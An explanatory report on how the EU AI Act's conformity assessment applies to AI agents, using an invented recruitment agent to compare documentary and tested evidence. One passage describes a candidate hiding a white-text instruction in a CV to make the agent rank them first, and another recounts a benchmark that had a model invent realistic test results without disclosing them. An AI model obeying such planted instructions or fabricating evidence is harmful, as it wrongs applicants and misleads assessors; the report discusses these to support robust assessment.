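# Documents and Tested Behaviour in the Conformity Assessment of AI Agents

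## Conformity assessment, AI agents and two kinds of evidence

Conformity assessment is the process by which a manufacturer shows that a product meets the relevant legal requirements before it goes on sale. The European Union has long used it for goods such as toys, machinery and medical devices. The EU's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) extends it to "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems with a safety role in certain regulated products and those for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. The duties for these systems are already law, but they start to apply only in December 2027 for the listed uses and in August 2028 for regulated products, according to the European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

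Some of the systems that will need this assessment are AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps and act on other software. A company that sells an agent can show an assessor documents about how it built the agent, or evidence of what the agent did in tests. It is unclear how far either shows that the agent meets the law.

### How EU product law works

Until the 1980s, European legislators tried to write the technical detail of each product into law. Progress was slow, partly because member states had to agree unanimously. In 1985 their governments agreed that legislation would set only "essential requirements", broad statements of what a product must achieve, and that European standards bodies would work out the detail. For example, the law requires that an electric kettle not endanger the person using it, while a standard specifies how much current may leak through the casing and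 how to measure it.

Following the standard is voluntary. A manufacturer who follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume the product meets the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer who uses another technical solution has to show that it meets those requirements equally well.

The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) sets out the general template for the rest of the process. The manufacturer draws up a technical file, carries out the assessment or has someone else do it, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the conformity mark (CE) on the product. For most kettles, no public authority looks at the product before it reaches the shop. Authorities check goods already on sale and can order unsafe ones off the market.

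The AI Act takes over this structure almost whole. Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou (2025), in *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act*, a step-by-step guide, list what an assessment has to cover:

- a risk management system
- data and data governance
- technical documentation
- record-keeping, including automatic logs
- transparency towards the organisations that use the system
- human oversight
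- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The list includes both things an organisation has, such as a risk management system and a technical file, and properties of the AI system, such as accuracy. An assessor can ask to see the first kind, but nobody can establish accuracy by reading a policy.

The Act also assigns roles, defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The **provider** develops the AI system, or has another company develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. The **deployer** uses the system in its work. A **notified body** is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. The **market surveillance authority** is the public authority that checks systems already on the market. Depending on the type of system, the provider either assesses it alone or brings in a notified body. In both cases the CE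 mark is the provider's statement that the system conforms.

All of this depends on the system's "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The Act even defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. The provider therefore defines the purpose against which it assesses its own system, though not with complete freedom. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a non-binding consultation draft, a system that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything will generally count as high-risk, especially where high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. Ruling out such uses in the terms of service does not help if the provider's marketing promotes them.

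Roles can also shift. If an employer takes a general-purpose assistant that was not high-risk and uses it to screen job applicants, the employer changes the assistant's intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties, including the duty to show conformity.

After the sale, the provider must keep collecting data about how the system performs in use, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. A later change may count as a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) treats these duties, together with the assessment before sale, as one mechanism for governing systems that change over time.

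### What an AI agent is

The AI Act does not define an agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of guidance for companies, holds that the Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model are broad enough to cover agents, so the ordinary rules apply. The Commission calls its thinking on the subject "only preliminary".

*AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical description, based on what an agent does. An agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks and chooses their order. It calls on outside tools, such as databases, web browsers or email. It carries out intermediate steps without a person approving each one, and those steps change things outside the agent, for example by sending a message, changing a file or making a payment. It then evaluates the results and adjusts its plan, perhaps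 by retrying, trying something else or passing the matter to a person. Nannini and colleagues regard tool use as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

This report uses a recruitment agent as an example, here and later. The agent, the company that sells it and all numbers about them are invented. An employer advertises a vacancy and 400 people apply. The agent reads the applications, ranks the candidates and proposes 20 for interview. A recruiter approves this shortlist as a whole. The agent then books the interviews in the managers' calendars and emails rejections to the other 380 candidates without further approval. The company that sells the agent is the provider, and the employer is the deployer. The agent uses a third company's general-purpose AI model to read and write text.

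The invented example is plausible. Nannini and colleagues include a very similar agent in their catalogue of common types, connected to applicant-tracking software, a calendar, email and an internal personnel database. They class it as high-risk because the Act lists recruitment among its sensitive uses.

The European Commission's draft guidelines likewise treat a tool that ranks candidates as high-risk even if a recruiter reviews the ranking and can override it, because the ranking is still a main input to the decision. The provider also could not avoid this classification by selling the reading, ranking and emailing functions as separate modules, because the draft treats linked agentic systems as a single system when together they serve a high-risk purpose.

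As Nannini and colleagues explain, an agent built on another company's model involves two objects of regulation. The model has its own rules, which bind its supplier, while the provider of the agent answers for the complete system. So the recruitment company must show that its agent conforms even though another firm trained the model that performs most of the agent's work, and that firm may hold the training records.

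### Why agents strain the method

Nannini and colleagues report that earlier legal scholars found that agents fit poorly with several of the Act's assumptions: that a product is a discrete object, that its risks stay the same, and that each company has a fixed role. People who test agents face the same problem in practice.

A kettle has one function, and a laboratory can test it under most of the conditions that matter. Suppose the recruitment agent has six tools, for opening applications, querying the personnel database, writing to the ranking, reading calendars, booking meetings and sending email. If it takes ten steps and may use any tool at each, there are 6<sup>10</sup> sequences, or about 60 million. That figure leaves out what the agent writes in each email and what candidates put in their applications. Most of these sequences are senseless and a working agent would never produce them,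 but testers cannot list in advance all the ones it would produce, so they see only a sample.

Repeated runs also differ. Language models commonly choose their words partly at random, and a small difference early in an agent's run can change the later steps. The agent's environment also changes as calendars fill up and new applications arrive. Suppose testers run the same 400 applications through the agent ten times, and one candidate makes the shortlist in seven of the runs. Any single run would be misleading, because it would show the candidate as either shortlisted or not, without showing that the result varies.

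An ordinary software test compares the output with one expected answer, so it works poorly when outputs vary in this way. *VERA* (2026), which presents a dashboard for assessing language model systems against the AI Act, calls exact-output testing insufficient. For the recruitment agent, a useful claim would have to state how often a behaviour occurs.

An agent's errors can also take effect before anyone reviews them. If a conventional ranking program puts a good candidate in 300th place, the mistake has no effect until a recruiter acts on it. The agent sends that candidate a rejection and gives the interview slot to someone else. Correcting the ranking two days later does not retract the email, and the candidate may have taken another job. A tester therefore has to check the calendar and outgoing mail as well as the ranking, to find failures such as a rejection sent to the wrong person or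 an interview booked twice.

### Documentary and behavioural evidence

Documentary evidence shows that a procedure exists or that someone followed it. For the recruitment agent, it might be a risk management plan, a policy on training data, or a signed record that a manager reviewed the plan in March. Behavioural evidence comes from observing what the system did under stated conditions, or what the people overseeing it did. It might be the agent's rankings of 400 test applications over ten runs, or the number of planted errors recruiters caught before approving a shortlist.

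Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*. They break the Act's requirements down into concrete checks of two kinds: "controls", which concern processes, documents and organisational safeguards, and "testing", which evaluates a system's behaviour empirically. They call the two complementary, since controls establish who is accountable and make decisions traceable, while testing provides empirical evidence of compliance.

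The balance between controls and tests varies a good deal from one requirement to another. Of the seven checks that Buscemi and colleagues propose for technical robustness and safety, five are tests. All seven of their checks for human oversight are controls, including the check that an operator can take over the system at any time. That check could just as well be a test that times an operator taking over the system.

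The two kinds of evidence overlap more than the definitions suggest, because a test report is a document that records behaviour. For several of the checks that Buscemi and colleagues class as tests, the assessor has to establish whether testing has happened, for example whether anyone has deliberately injected faults to see how the system copes. An assessor could do that by reading the provider's report, without seeing the system run. It is more useful to ask how closely the assessor can examine the observed behaviour than whether the evidence is a document or a test. A report that gives the version of the agent, the inputs, the number of runs and the definition of a failure lets someone else repeat the test. A statement in the file that the agent "performed well in testing" is a claim about behaviour with very little evidence to support it.

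*VERA* reports that, in current practice, results for a requirement cannot always be traced to the individual test items behind them, and the documentation need not record the exact run that produced a figure. An assessor who finds "94% accuracy" in such documentation may be unable to tell which version of the agent achieved it, or whether it was the best of several attempts.

Convincing files are also easy to produce. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for language models that judge compliance with AI regulation, used a language model to write the sample technical documentation to be judged. The model was prompted to invent evidence where necessary, to keep the invented figures realistic (for example, those for adversarial testing) and not to disclose that they were fictional. This was done for research and is not evidence that providers do the same, but it shows that a section of a technical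 file can contain plausible test results when no system was tested.

Honest providers may soon use the same technology. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) surveyed practitioners who turn needs and legal duties into software requirements. Of the respondents, 60% were willing to delegate documentation and traceability to AI agents, and 67% were willing to delegate writing test cases and acceptance criteria. They also reported being unsure what the Act's obligations mean in a concrete project and lacking systematic, testable ways to validate compliance.

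### What can an assessor check?

There is a serious case that procedures are all an assessor can check in an open-ended system. If tests cover only a small part of what an agent might do, a pass reveals little about the rest. A provider with a sound method for finding hazards, restricting the agent's access and correcting faults has some chance of catching problems that no tester thought of. Some of Nannini and colleagues' recommendations fit this view. They hold that the provider's basic task is to make a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons, and they want limits on the agent's privileges placed outside the language model. An assessor can inspect such limits directly. For example, if the recruitment agent has no credentials for the payroll system, nothing a candidate writes in an application will give it any.

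The opposing argument is that procedures describe what the provider's staff do and give little information about the agent. Two companies could follow the same risk management procedure exactly and end up with agents that treat candidates with a career gap quite differently. Studying the design more closely may not reveal the difference. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview acknowledges that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged, for example in hiring. An assessor who cannot find the reasons can still compare what happens to similar candidates.

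Testers can estimate how often the agent wrongly rejects a qualified candidate without trying all 60 million sequences. They need enough applications that resemble the real ones, and enough runs. The argument from the number of possible actions is therefore weaker than it first looks, though it has more force for rare failures, which a sample can easily miss, and for situations unlike any in the test.

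The Act's definitions do not limit an assessor to documents. They include testing, certification and inspection among a conformity assessment body's activities, and they give "verifying the conformity of the AI system" as one aim of testing in real-world conditions. How much of a system's behaviour an assessor gets to examine depends first on which assessment procedure the provider has to follow.

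## Choosing the assessment procedure and seeing what it lets the assessor examine

The procedure depends on whether a system is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product or because of a listed use. Under Article 6, a system in a regulated product is high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment. Annex III lists the uses under eight areas. The recruitment agent falls under point 4, which includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

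### Can the provider claim an exemption?

A use on the list does not always make a system high-risk. Article 6(3), as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm. To qualify, a system must do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
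- improve the result of something a person has already done
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment in one of the listed areas

The recruitment company cannot rely on the last of these, even though a recruiter approves the shortlist and the agent arguably just prepares that decision, because the exemption never covers a system that profiles people. In EU data protection law, profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. An agent that ranks applicants by how well they would do the job is profiling them. An agent that only booked interviews with candidates a recruiter had already picked would be more likely to qualify.

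Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. A provider that relies on it has to write down its reasoning before the sale, register the system in an EU database and show the reasoning to the authorities if they ask. The European Commission's draft guidelines make the provider responsible for the classification, which nobody approves in advance, under the supervision of the market surveillance authorities.

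### Three procedures

Under Article 43, providers of systems in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, education and credit scoring, must use **internal control**, which means they assess their systems without a notified body. The recruitment company therefore cannot obtain a notified body's certificate under the Act. It could pay a private auditor, but the audit would have no special legal status. According to a recital to the original Act, legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had experience of product safety and the risks here are of a different kind. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to hiring and the other areas.

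The remaining area, biometrics, covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories by their physical features or infer their emotions. Suppose a company sells a security agent that searches camera recordings for a face and alerts guards when it finds a match. If the company has fully applied harmonised standards for the Act's core requirements, it can choose between internal control and a **notified body**. If the standards do not exist, or the company has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body. VDE, a German electrotechnical association that also tests products, describes the same rule. For a system that police or immigration authorities will use, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

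The **product's own law** determines how an agent in a regulated product is assessed. For example, if a hospital uses an agent that reads patient monitors and adjusts the dose from a drug pump, the assessment follows the medical device procedure and includes the AI Act's core requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a check of the provider's quality management system. It also specified that the provider follows the product procedure when a system falls under both product law and Annex III.

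Some product laws let a manufacturer do without a notified body if it has followed harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer keeps this option when the product contains high-risk AI, but only if it has also applied standards that cover all of the AI Act's core requirements.

The European Parliament research service reports that one of those standards, on quality management systems, appeared in October 2026 and that the rest were still in development. The Act treats quality management as a separate duty from its core requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy, so the published standard does not open the route without a notified body. If the high-risk rules applied today, the security agent would need a notified body, and so would any product whose manufacturer had hoped to rely on standards. The only exception would be if the Commission adopted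 "common specifications", technical rules that can substitute for the standards.

Where standards are missing, an agent that matches faces needs an outside assessor. The recruitment agent would not need one, so its provider would assess compliance itself, with less guidance on what counts as enough.

The European Union's amending regulation also moves machinery to a sectoral approach, so most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to products such as an agent that controls a factory robot. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For several other product laws, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which AI Act duties it can limit because the product law already gives equal or better protection.

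### What the provider examines under internal control

The Act sets out the procedure in *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, which is half a page long and contains three checks.

The provider first verifies that its quality management system (its documented policies and procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its systems) meets Article 17 of the Act. At the recruitment company, a compliance officer might confirm that a written procedure requires tests before every release and names the person responsible for them. Because all of this evidence is documentary, the officer could complete much of the check before the company had a working agent.

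The provider then examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the Act's core requirements. Behavioural evidence can enter here as a record, because the documentation has to include test logs and signed test reports. The officer reads that developers ran 400 test applications through the agent ten times, and what they found. A careful officer who thought ten runs were too few would ask the developers to do more. Annex VI does not indicate when more runs are necessary or require anyone to run the agent again.

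Finally, the provider verifies that the design and development process and the post-market monitoring are consistent with the technical documentation. This can uncover serious problems. Suppose the file reports tests on version 3.1 of the agent, but the release records show that customers will receive version 3.3, which has new instructions and access to one more tool. The comparison would show that nobody had tested the version on sale, but someone would still have to run version 3.3 to learn how it treats candidates.

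Practical guides to the procedure also tend to focus on documents. In their step on assessing conformity, Serban and colleagues ask, among other questions, whether a risk management system is "in place" and whether the provider has drawn up technical documentation, both of which the provider can answer without running the agent.

The provider is free to go further. It has the agent, the test data and the people who built the agent, and it could run another thousand applications overnight at little cost, which an outside assessor would struggle to do. But the provider also wants to sell the product, so it has an obvious reason to read a borderline result generously when it decides whether the tests are sufficient, and no outsider has to look at the file before the agent goes on sale.

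### What a notified body can demand

The procedure with a notified body, described on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, also starts from the quality management system and the technical documentation. Even its certificate is called a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". This procedure differs in what the assessor can do when the documents are not convincing.

Under point 4.3, the notified body examines the technical documentation and, where relevant and necessary for its task, gets full access to the provider's training, validation and testing data sets. With the security agent, it could check whether the test recordings include crowds and poor light, and whether the faces vary in age and skin colour. It could also look for recordings that appear in both the training and the test data, which would make the agent seem more accurate than it is. These checks don't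 require running the agent, but they make the provider's reported results much easier to judge.

Under point 4.4, the notified body may require the provider to supply more evidence or carry out further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the notified body "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate". So a notified body that distrusts the provider's results should not simply accept a better-written report. The words "adequate" and "as appropriate" give the body a lot of discretion over how much testing to do.

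An agent is also harder to test independently than a program that only returns an answer. The security agent needs recordings to search, an alarm system to send alerts to, and guards who respond. Annex VII does not specify who supplies this environment. If the notified body uses the provider's environment, it will observe the agent under conditions the provider arranged.

Point 4.5 covers access to the trained model and its parameters, the numbers set during training that determine what the model produces. The notified body can get this access only by a reasoned request, after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of verifying conformity and found them insufficient. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

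It makes sense to test an agent before seeking access to its model. An agent's behaviour depends on its instructions, tools and permissions as well as on the model, and an assessor can observe their combined effect only by running the whole system. Access to the model might help with questions that a limited number of runs cannot settle, such as whether some rare input changes the agent's behaviour. But a model has an enormous number of parameters, and an assessor would need specialised methods to learn much from them.

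The notified body's powers continue after it issues the certificate. It audits the provider periodically, can enter the premises where the provider designs and tests its systems, and can run more tests on the certified system during an audit. Under the amended Article 43, notified bodies that work under product law have the same powers over data, tests, models and audits. The drug-pump agent could therefore face the same demands as the security agent, in addition to those of medical device law.

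It is not yet clear how often notified bodies will use their power to test. According to VDE, the planned standard prEN 18285 will set out the types of evidence needed for each of the Act's requirements. If the standard allows a policy document as evidence where a test is possible, notified bodies will have little reason to run the agent.

The European Union's amending regulation created a list of codes for the types of system that a notified body can apply to assess, and one code covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". However, no notified body will assess the recruitment agent while hiring remains under internal control.

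### What suppliers must hand over

A right to examine a model is of little use if the provider, like the recruitment company, rents the model from another firm. The company may not know when its supplier changes something.

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with a model, tool, service or component. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The article does not list what this includes, so the recruitment company has to negotiate. It would want a fixed version of the model to test, warning before any change, and an account of the model's known weaknesses. A small company may not get all of that from a large supplier, although the Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for such contracts.

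The duty does not apply to suppliers that make tools or components, other than general-purpose AI models, publicly available under a free and open-source licence. A company that releases a general-purpose AI model for anyone to download therefore still has the duty, but Article 25 does not explain how it could make a written agreement with everyone who downloads the model.

A different rule, in Article 25(2), applies when another company becomes the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must cooperate with the new provider. The 2026 amendment specifies that the original provider must, where relevant, supply technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, explain known limitations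 and ways the system fails, and give targeted technical access, "including for testing and validation". Trade secrets keep their legal protection. Breaches of either duty can now lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with lower limits for smaller companies.

However, the original provider owes none of this cooperation if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

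The exception matters most for general-purpose agents. An employer might start using an office agent to screen job applicants even though its provider named no high-risk purpose. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the agent is high-risk from the start if the provider advertises it for all kinds of work without consistent limits, and the provider's own assessment then has to cover hiring.

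Suppose instead that the provider sells the agent for a specific, harmless purpose, such as taking minutes at meetings, and says nothing about changing it into something else. The employer becomes the provider if it uses the agent to screen applicants. It then has to complete internal control itself, but it can demand documents and access for testing from the original provider.

If the original company has clearly and consistently ruled out high-risk uses, the employer has the same duties but no right to that help. It has to examine technical documentation that it may never receive and compare it with a development process that it cannot see. It can still run the agent on old applications, vary one detail at a time and compare the rankings. Those tests might reveal a good deal about how the agent treats candidates, but they would not complete the procedure, because two of the three checks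 concern how the agent was designed and developed. Unless the original company helps voluntarily, the employer probably cannot lawfully use the agent for hiring.

The line between these cases is uncertain. In June, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, described the Commission's separate guidelines on Article 25 as still under development.

### What authorities can examine after the sale

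The market surveillance authority is the first outsider with a right to examine the recruitment agent, and by then the agent may already be rejecting applicants. Article 74, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, gives the authority full access to the provider's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, as far as the authority's task requires. The authority can also obtain the source code by reasoned request if it needs the code to assess conformity and if testing and other checks based on the provider's data and documents have proved insufficient.

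An agent's source code is distinct from its model's parameters. It includes the program around the model, which controls what tools the agent can use and when it must ask a person. An inspector could learn from it whether the recruitment agent can technically send a rejection before the recruiter approves the shortlist. Of the two, Article 74 mentions only source code and Annex VII only parameters.

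The authority also has the general powers that EU law gives to inspectors of ordinary products. These include acquiring samples under a cover identity to examine them, which Article 74 allows inspectors to do remotely. In principle, an inspector could pose as an employer, open an account, advertise an invented vacancy and submit pairs of applications that differ only in the candidate's name. Because the provider could not prepare, the result could reflect normal behaviour better than a test the provider had arranged.

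If the same company or group makes both the agent and the underlying model, supervision generally passes from the national authority to the AI Office. This would happen if the firm that supplies the recruitment company's model began selling its own hiring agent. The European Union's amending regulation gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority and lets it order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them. It also makes the AI Office responsible for assessing such a system before it is sold, if the system needs an outside assessor, although notified bodies carry out the assessment on its behalf.

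Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request documents through the market surveillance authority. If the documents are not enough to establish whether discrimination has occurred, these bodies can ask the authority to organise tests.

| Who looks | When | At what | May they run the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, under internal control | Before sale | Its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process | Yes, but the procedure does not require a new run |
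| Notified body, for biometric systems | Before sale and during later audits | Quality management system, technical documentation, data sets and premises; model parameters as a last resort | Yes; it can demand more tests, and must do its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory |
| Notified body, under product law | Before sale and during later audits | The same, plus whatever the product law requires | Yes, on the same terms |
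| Market surveillance authority | After sale | Documentation, data sets and logs; source code as a last resort | Yes, including under a cover identity |
| AI Office, where one group makes both agent and model | Mainly after sale | The same as a market surveillance authority, plus explanations from the company | Yes; it can order access |
| Equality bodies and similar | After sale | Documents, through the market surveillance authority | No, but they can ask the authority to organise tests |

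Authorities can also use the logs that the agent generates automatically while it works for employers, which do not exist before the sale. These could show what the agent did with an actual application and when it sent the rejection. Article 21 entitles authorities to the logs that the provider controls, but if the agent runs on an employer's own systems, the logs may be stored there. The employer must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. An authority that looks into a January rejection in September may find that the log no longer exists.

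## Turning the Act's requirements into claims that can be tested

Assessors have to compare the recruitment agent with very broadly worded requirements, because the same text also applies to exam marking, credit scoring and border control. Some of these require a result, which someone has to observe, and others require only a procedure, which documents can show.

### Which requirements demand a result?

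**Article 9**, on risk management, is mostly about procedure. The provider must identify the risks that the system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them (including those from foreseeable misuse) and take measures against them. It must repeat this throughout the system's life. At the recruitment company, this might produce a table of forty risks, each with a countermeasure and a responsible manager. Even a thorough table might not show whether the countermeasures work.

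However, Article 9 also contains the Act's clearest demand for tests. Paragraph 6, in Osborne Clarke's copy, requires the provider to test the system to find the best countermeasures and to ensure that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's requirements. Paragraph 8 requires the provider to do this before the sale, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose.

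A metric is a quantity that testers measure, such as the share of good candidates the agent shortlists. The Act doesn't define a probabilistic threshold, but the natural reading is a limit on how often something may happen, which suits a system whose behaviour varies between runs. The words "prior defined" mean that the provider must choose the threshold before it sees the results. If the agent finds 15 of the 20 best candidates, the provider cannot then set the target at 15.

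Under paragraph 5, the risk that remains after all the countermeasures must be "judged to be acceptable". The paragraph does not specify who makes this judgement, but under internal control the provider does.

**Article 12** requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. For the security agent that searches for faces, the article lists the minimum contents of the log, including the time of each use, the database searched and the people who verified the result. It gives no such list for the recruitment agent. That agent's logs only have to be good enough for certain purposes, such as spotting risks and letting the employer monitor the agent, so the company has to decide what to record.

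An assessor could establish that logs exist by reading the technical file. A better check would be to run the agent on one vacancy, give the log to someone who did not watch, and ask them to reconstruct what happened to one rejected candidate. The log would fail if they could not do so, for example because it contained only "email sent" 380 times.

**Article 15** is almost entirely about results. Paragraph 1 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Under paragraph 4, the system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. For the recruitment agent, one such fault could be a calendar program that stops responding halfway through a booking. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against outsiders who try to change what the system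 does. A candidate might hide an instruction in white text in a CV, telling the agent to rank that candidate first. An agent that obeyed would be hard to call resilient, even if the company had a good security policy.

In machine learning, "accuracy" usually means the share of answers that are right. The Act uses the word more broadly, as *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains. The paper cites the Commission's request for technical standards, which describes accuracy as the system's ability to perform the task its provider designed it for. An agent that ranks candidates, books interviews and sends rejections therefore has to do all three accurately.

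The other requirements are similarly mixed. Article 10 requires the data to have certain properties, such as test data being sufficiently representative, which an assessor can examine without running the agent. Article 14 requires a result, that people can oversee the system effectively. Article 17, on quality management, requires procedures.

Annex IV lists what the provider must include in the technical documentation to show that the system meets these requirements. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, point 2(g) covers the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics, the test logs, and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". Point 3 covers the expected overall accuracy and the accuracy for particular groups of people. Point 4 requires an explanation of why the metrics suit the system. Smaller companies may provide this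 documentation in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

A signature makes someone answerable for a test report, but the test itself may still be easy to pass. Annex IV also never mentions thresholds by name. Point 5 requires a detailed description of the risk management system, which should include thresholds, but a provider could fill in the points on testing without stating what result would have counted as a failure.

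### Who sets the pass mark?

The Act requires tests but leaves the provider to decide how well the system must perform. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide that decision into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what threshold to set. They argue that all four involve value judgements, because each affects which errors count and who suffers from them.

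Their main example is an app that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and whose makers advertised "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well in the general population. A metric that weights every error equally hides this, because a missed cancer counts no more than an unnecessary visit to the doctor.

The argument for letting providers set the threshold is that the right level depends on the use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues would want the melanoma detector to outperform dermatologists if it replaced their check-ups, but a lower level might be enough if it only supplemented visits to a general practitioner. They conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work across all the uses the Act covers. A fixed number would also go out of date as the technology improved, whereas the Act expects providers to keep up with the state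 of the art.

However, the provider profits from the sale, and the applicants harmed by the agent's errors have no say in the threshold. Two recruitment companies could set quite different thresholds for the same task and both put the CE mark on their agents, so an employer could not tell from the mark which agent was better. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues accept the need for flexibility but warn that it leaves room for choices that lead to harm. Under the Commission's guidance on product law, which they also cite, requirements should be precise enough for authorities to assess compliance even where no standards exist, but the word "appropriate" gives authorities little basis for that assessment.

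Uses vary, which is a good reason not to set a single threshold for all of them, but this objection is weaker for a narrow use such as shortlisting job applicants. Shortlisting is fairly similar at most employers, so authorities could at least agree on a common way to measure how well agents do it. Employers could then compare agents even if each provider kept its own threshold. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage such methods, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing them.

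A market surveillance authority can later decide that the threshold the provider chose was inappropriate, but it would have to argue from the circumstances of the case. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* page, a checklist from a German research institute, lists the suitability of accuracy thresholds among the points that need a contextual assessment rather than a yes-or-no answer.

Practical guidance has not yet filled the gap. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published a non-binding guide to accuracy that uses a fictional system for promoting employees as its example, which is close to the recruitment agent. The provider in the example chooses discounted cumulative gain, a metric that gives a ranking more credit for putting good candidates near the top. It also chooses a statistical test to check whether versions differ by more than chance would explain. The example includes no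 minimum score the system must reach. The guide does recommend comparing a system with a trivial one that always predicts the most common outcome, which would expose the problem with the melanoma claim.

The mapping by Buscemi and colleagues is more systematic. It covers eleven requirements, with checks taken from standards, audit manuals and research. It also records whether each check examines the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product. Only one of its five tests for robustness and safety, a deliberate attack on the system, examines the final product.

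That part of the mapping contains only one check for accuracy, which tests whether the model's confidence matches its performance. An agent could pass by being right 60% of the time when it reports 60% confidence, and still choose poor shortlists. Buscemi and colleagues do not present the mapping as exhaustive, so a provider can add other checks, as the recruitment company would need to do.

### Three claims about the recruitment agent

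The inventory of external actions that Nannini and colleagues recommend is a good starting point for writing claims, because each action can go wrong in its own way. The recruitment agent chooses a shortlist, books interviews and sends messages. The table turns "an appropriate level of accuracy" into three claims about version 3.3 of the agent, each next to a weak claim that could appear in its place in the technical file. As before, all numbers are invented.

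| Subject | Testable claim | Weak claim |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlist | Of the 20 candidates a panel of recruiters would interview, the agent shortlists at least 16 on average | "The agent selects candidates with 94% accuracy" |
| Equal treatment | If only the first name changes, from a man's to a woman's, the shortlisting rate changes by no more than 2 percentage points | "Changing the name altered the outcome in under 2% of tests" |
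| Messages and bookings | At most 1 vacancy in 100 involves a message to the wrong candidate, a message sent before the recruiter's approval, or a double booking | "The agent completed 99.9% of its actions without error" |

To test the shortlist claim, the company takes ten past vacancies from different employers, with 400 applications each. Three recruiters read every application without seeing the agent's ranking and agree on 20 candidates per vacancy. The agent then handles each vacancy ten times, with the same instructions and tools that customers will get.

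The company sets the threshold at 16 because it found that a recruiter working alone picks 15 of the panel's 20 on average. It requires the agent to do slightly better because the agent replaces that recruiter's first reading and, once someone has approved the shortlist, rejects everyone not on it. A lower threshold might be reasonable if the agent only suggested an order in which a recruiter should read all 400 applications. However, the claim measures agreement with recruiters, who can be wrong or prejudiced, and does not measure who would have done the job well.

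The weak claim of 94% accuracy describes a much worse agent than 16 out of 20 does, even though it sounds better. At 94%, the agent makes 24 errors in 400. Since both lists have 20 names, 12 of those errors are good candidates it missed and 12 are people it chose instead, so it has found only 8 of the panel's 20. An agent that found 16 would score 98%. Even an agent that missed all 20 and chose 20 others would score 90%, because it would still be right about the remaining 360.

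For **equal treatment**, testers take 1,000 applications from candidates who came close to the cut-off in an earlier run. They make two versions of each, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, and enter each version in a separate run against the same 399 competitors. When the company tried this with two identical copies, the shortlisting rates differed by up to 2 percentage points by chance. It sees no justification for any real difference between men and women, so it sets the threshold at 2 points, the limit of what the test can detect. A real difference of one point could still go unnoticed unless the company tested more applications.

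The weak claim comes from the same kind of test, except that the testers drew the applications at random from all 400. Most applicants have no chance of an interview under any name. Suppose 20 of the 400 (5%) are close enough to the cut-off for the name to matter, and the agent turns down the woman's version in 30% of those cases. The outcome then changes in only 1.5% of all tests, so the claim is true even though the agent discriminates heavily.

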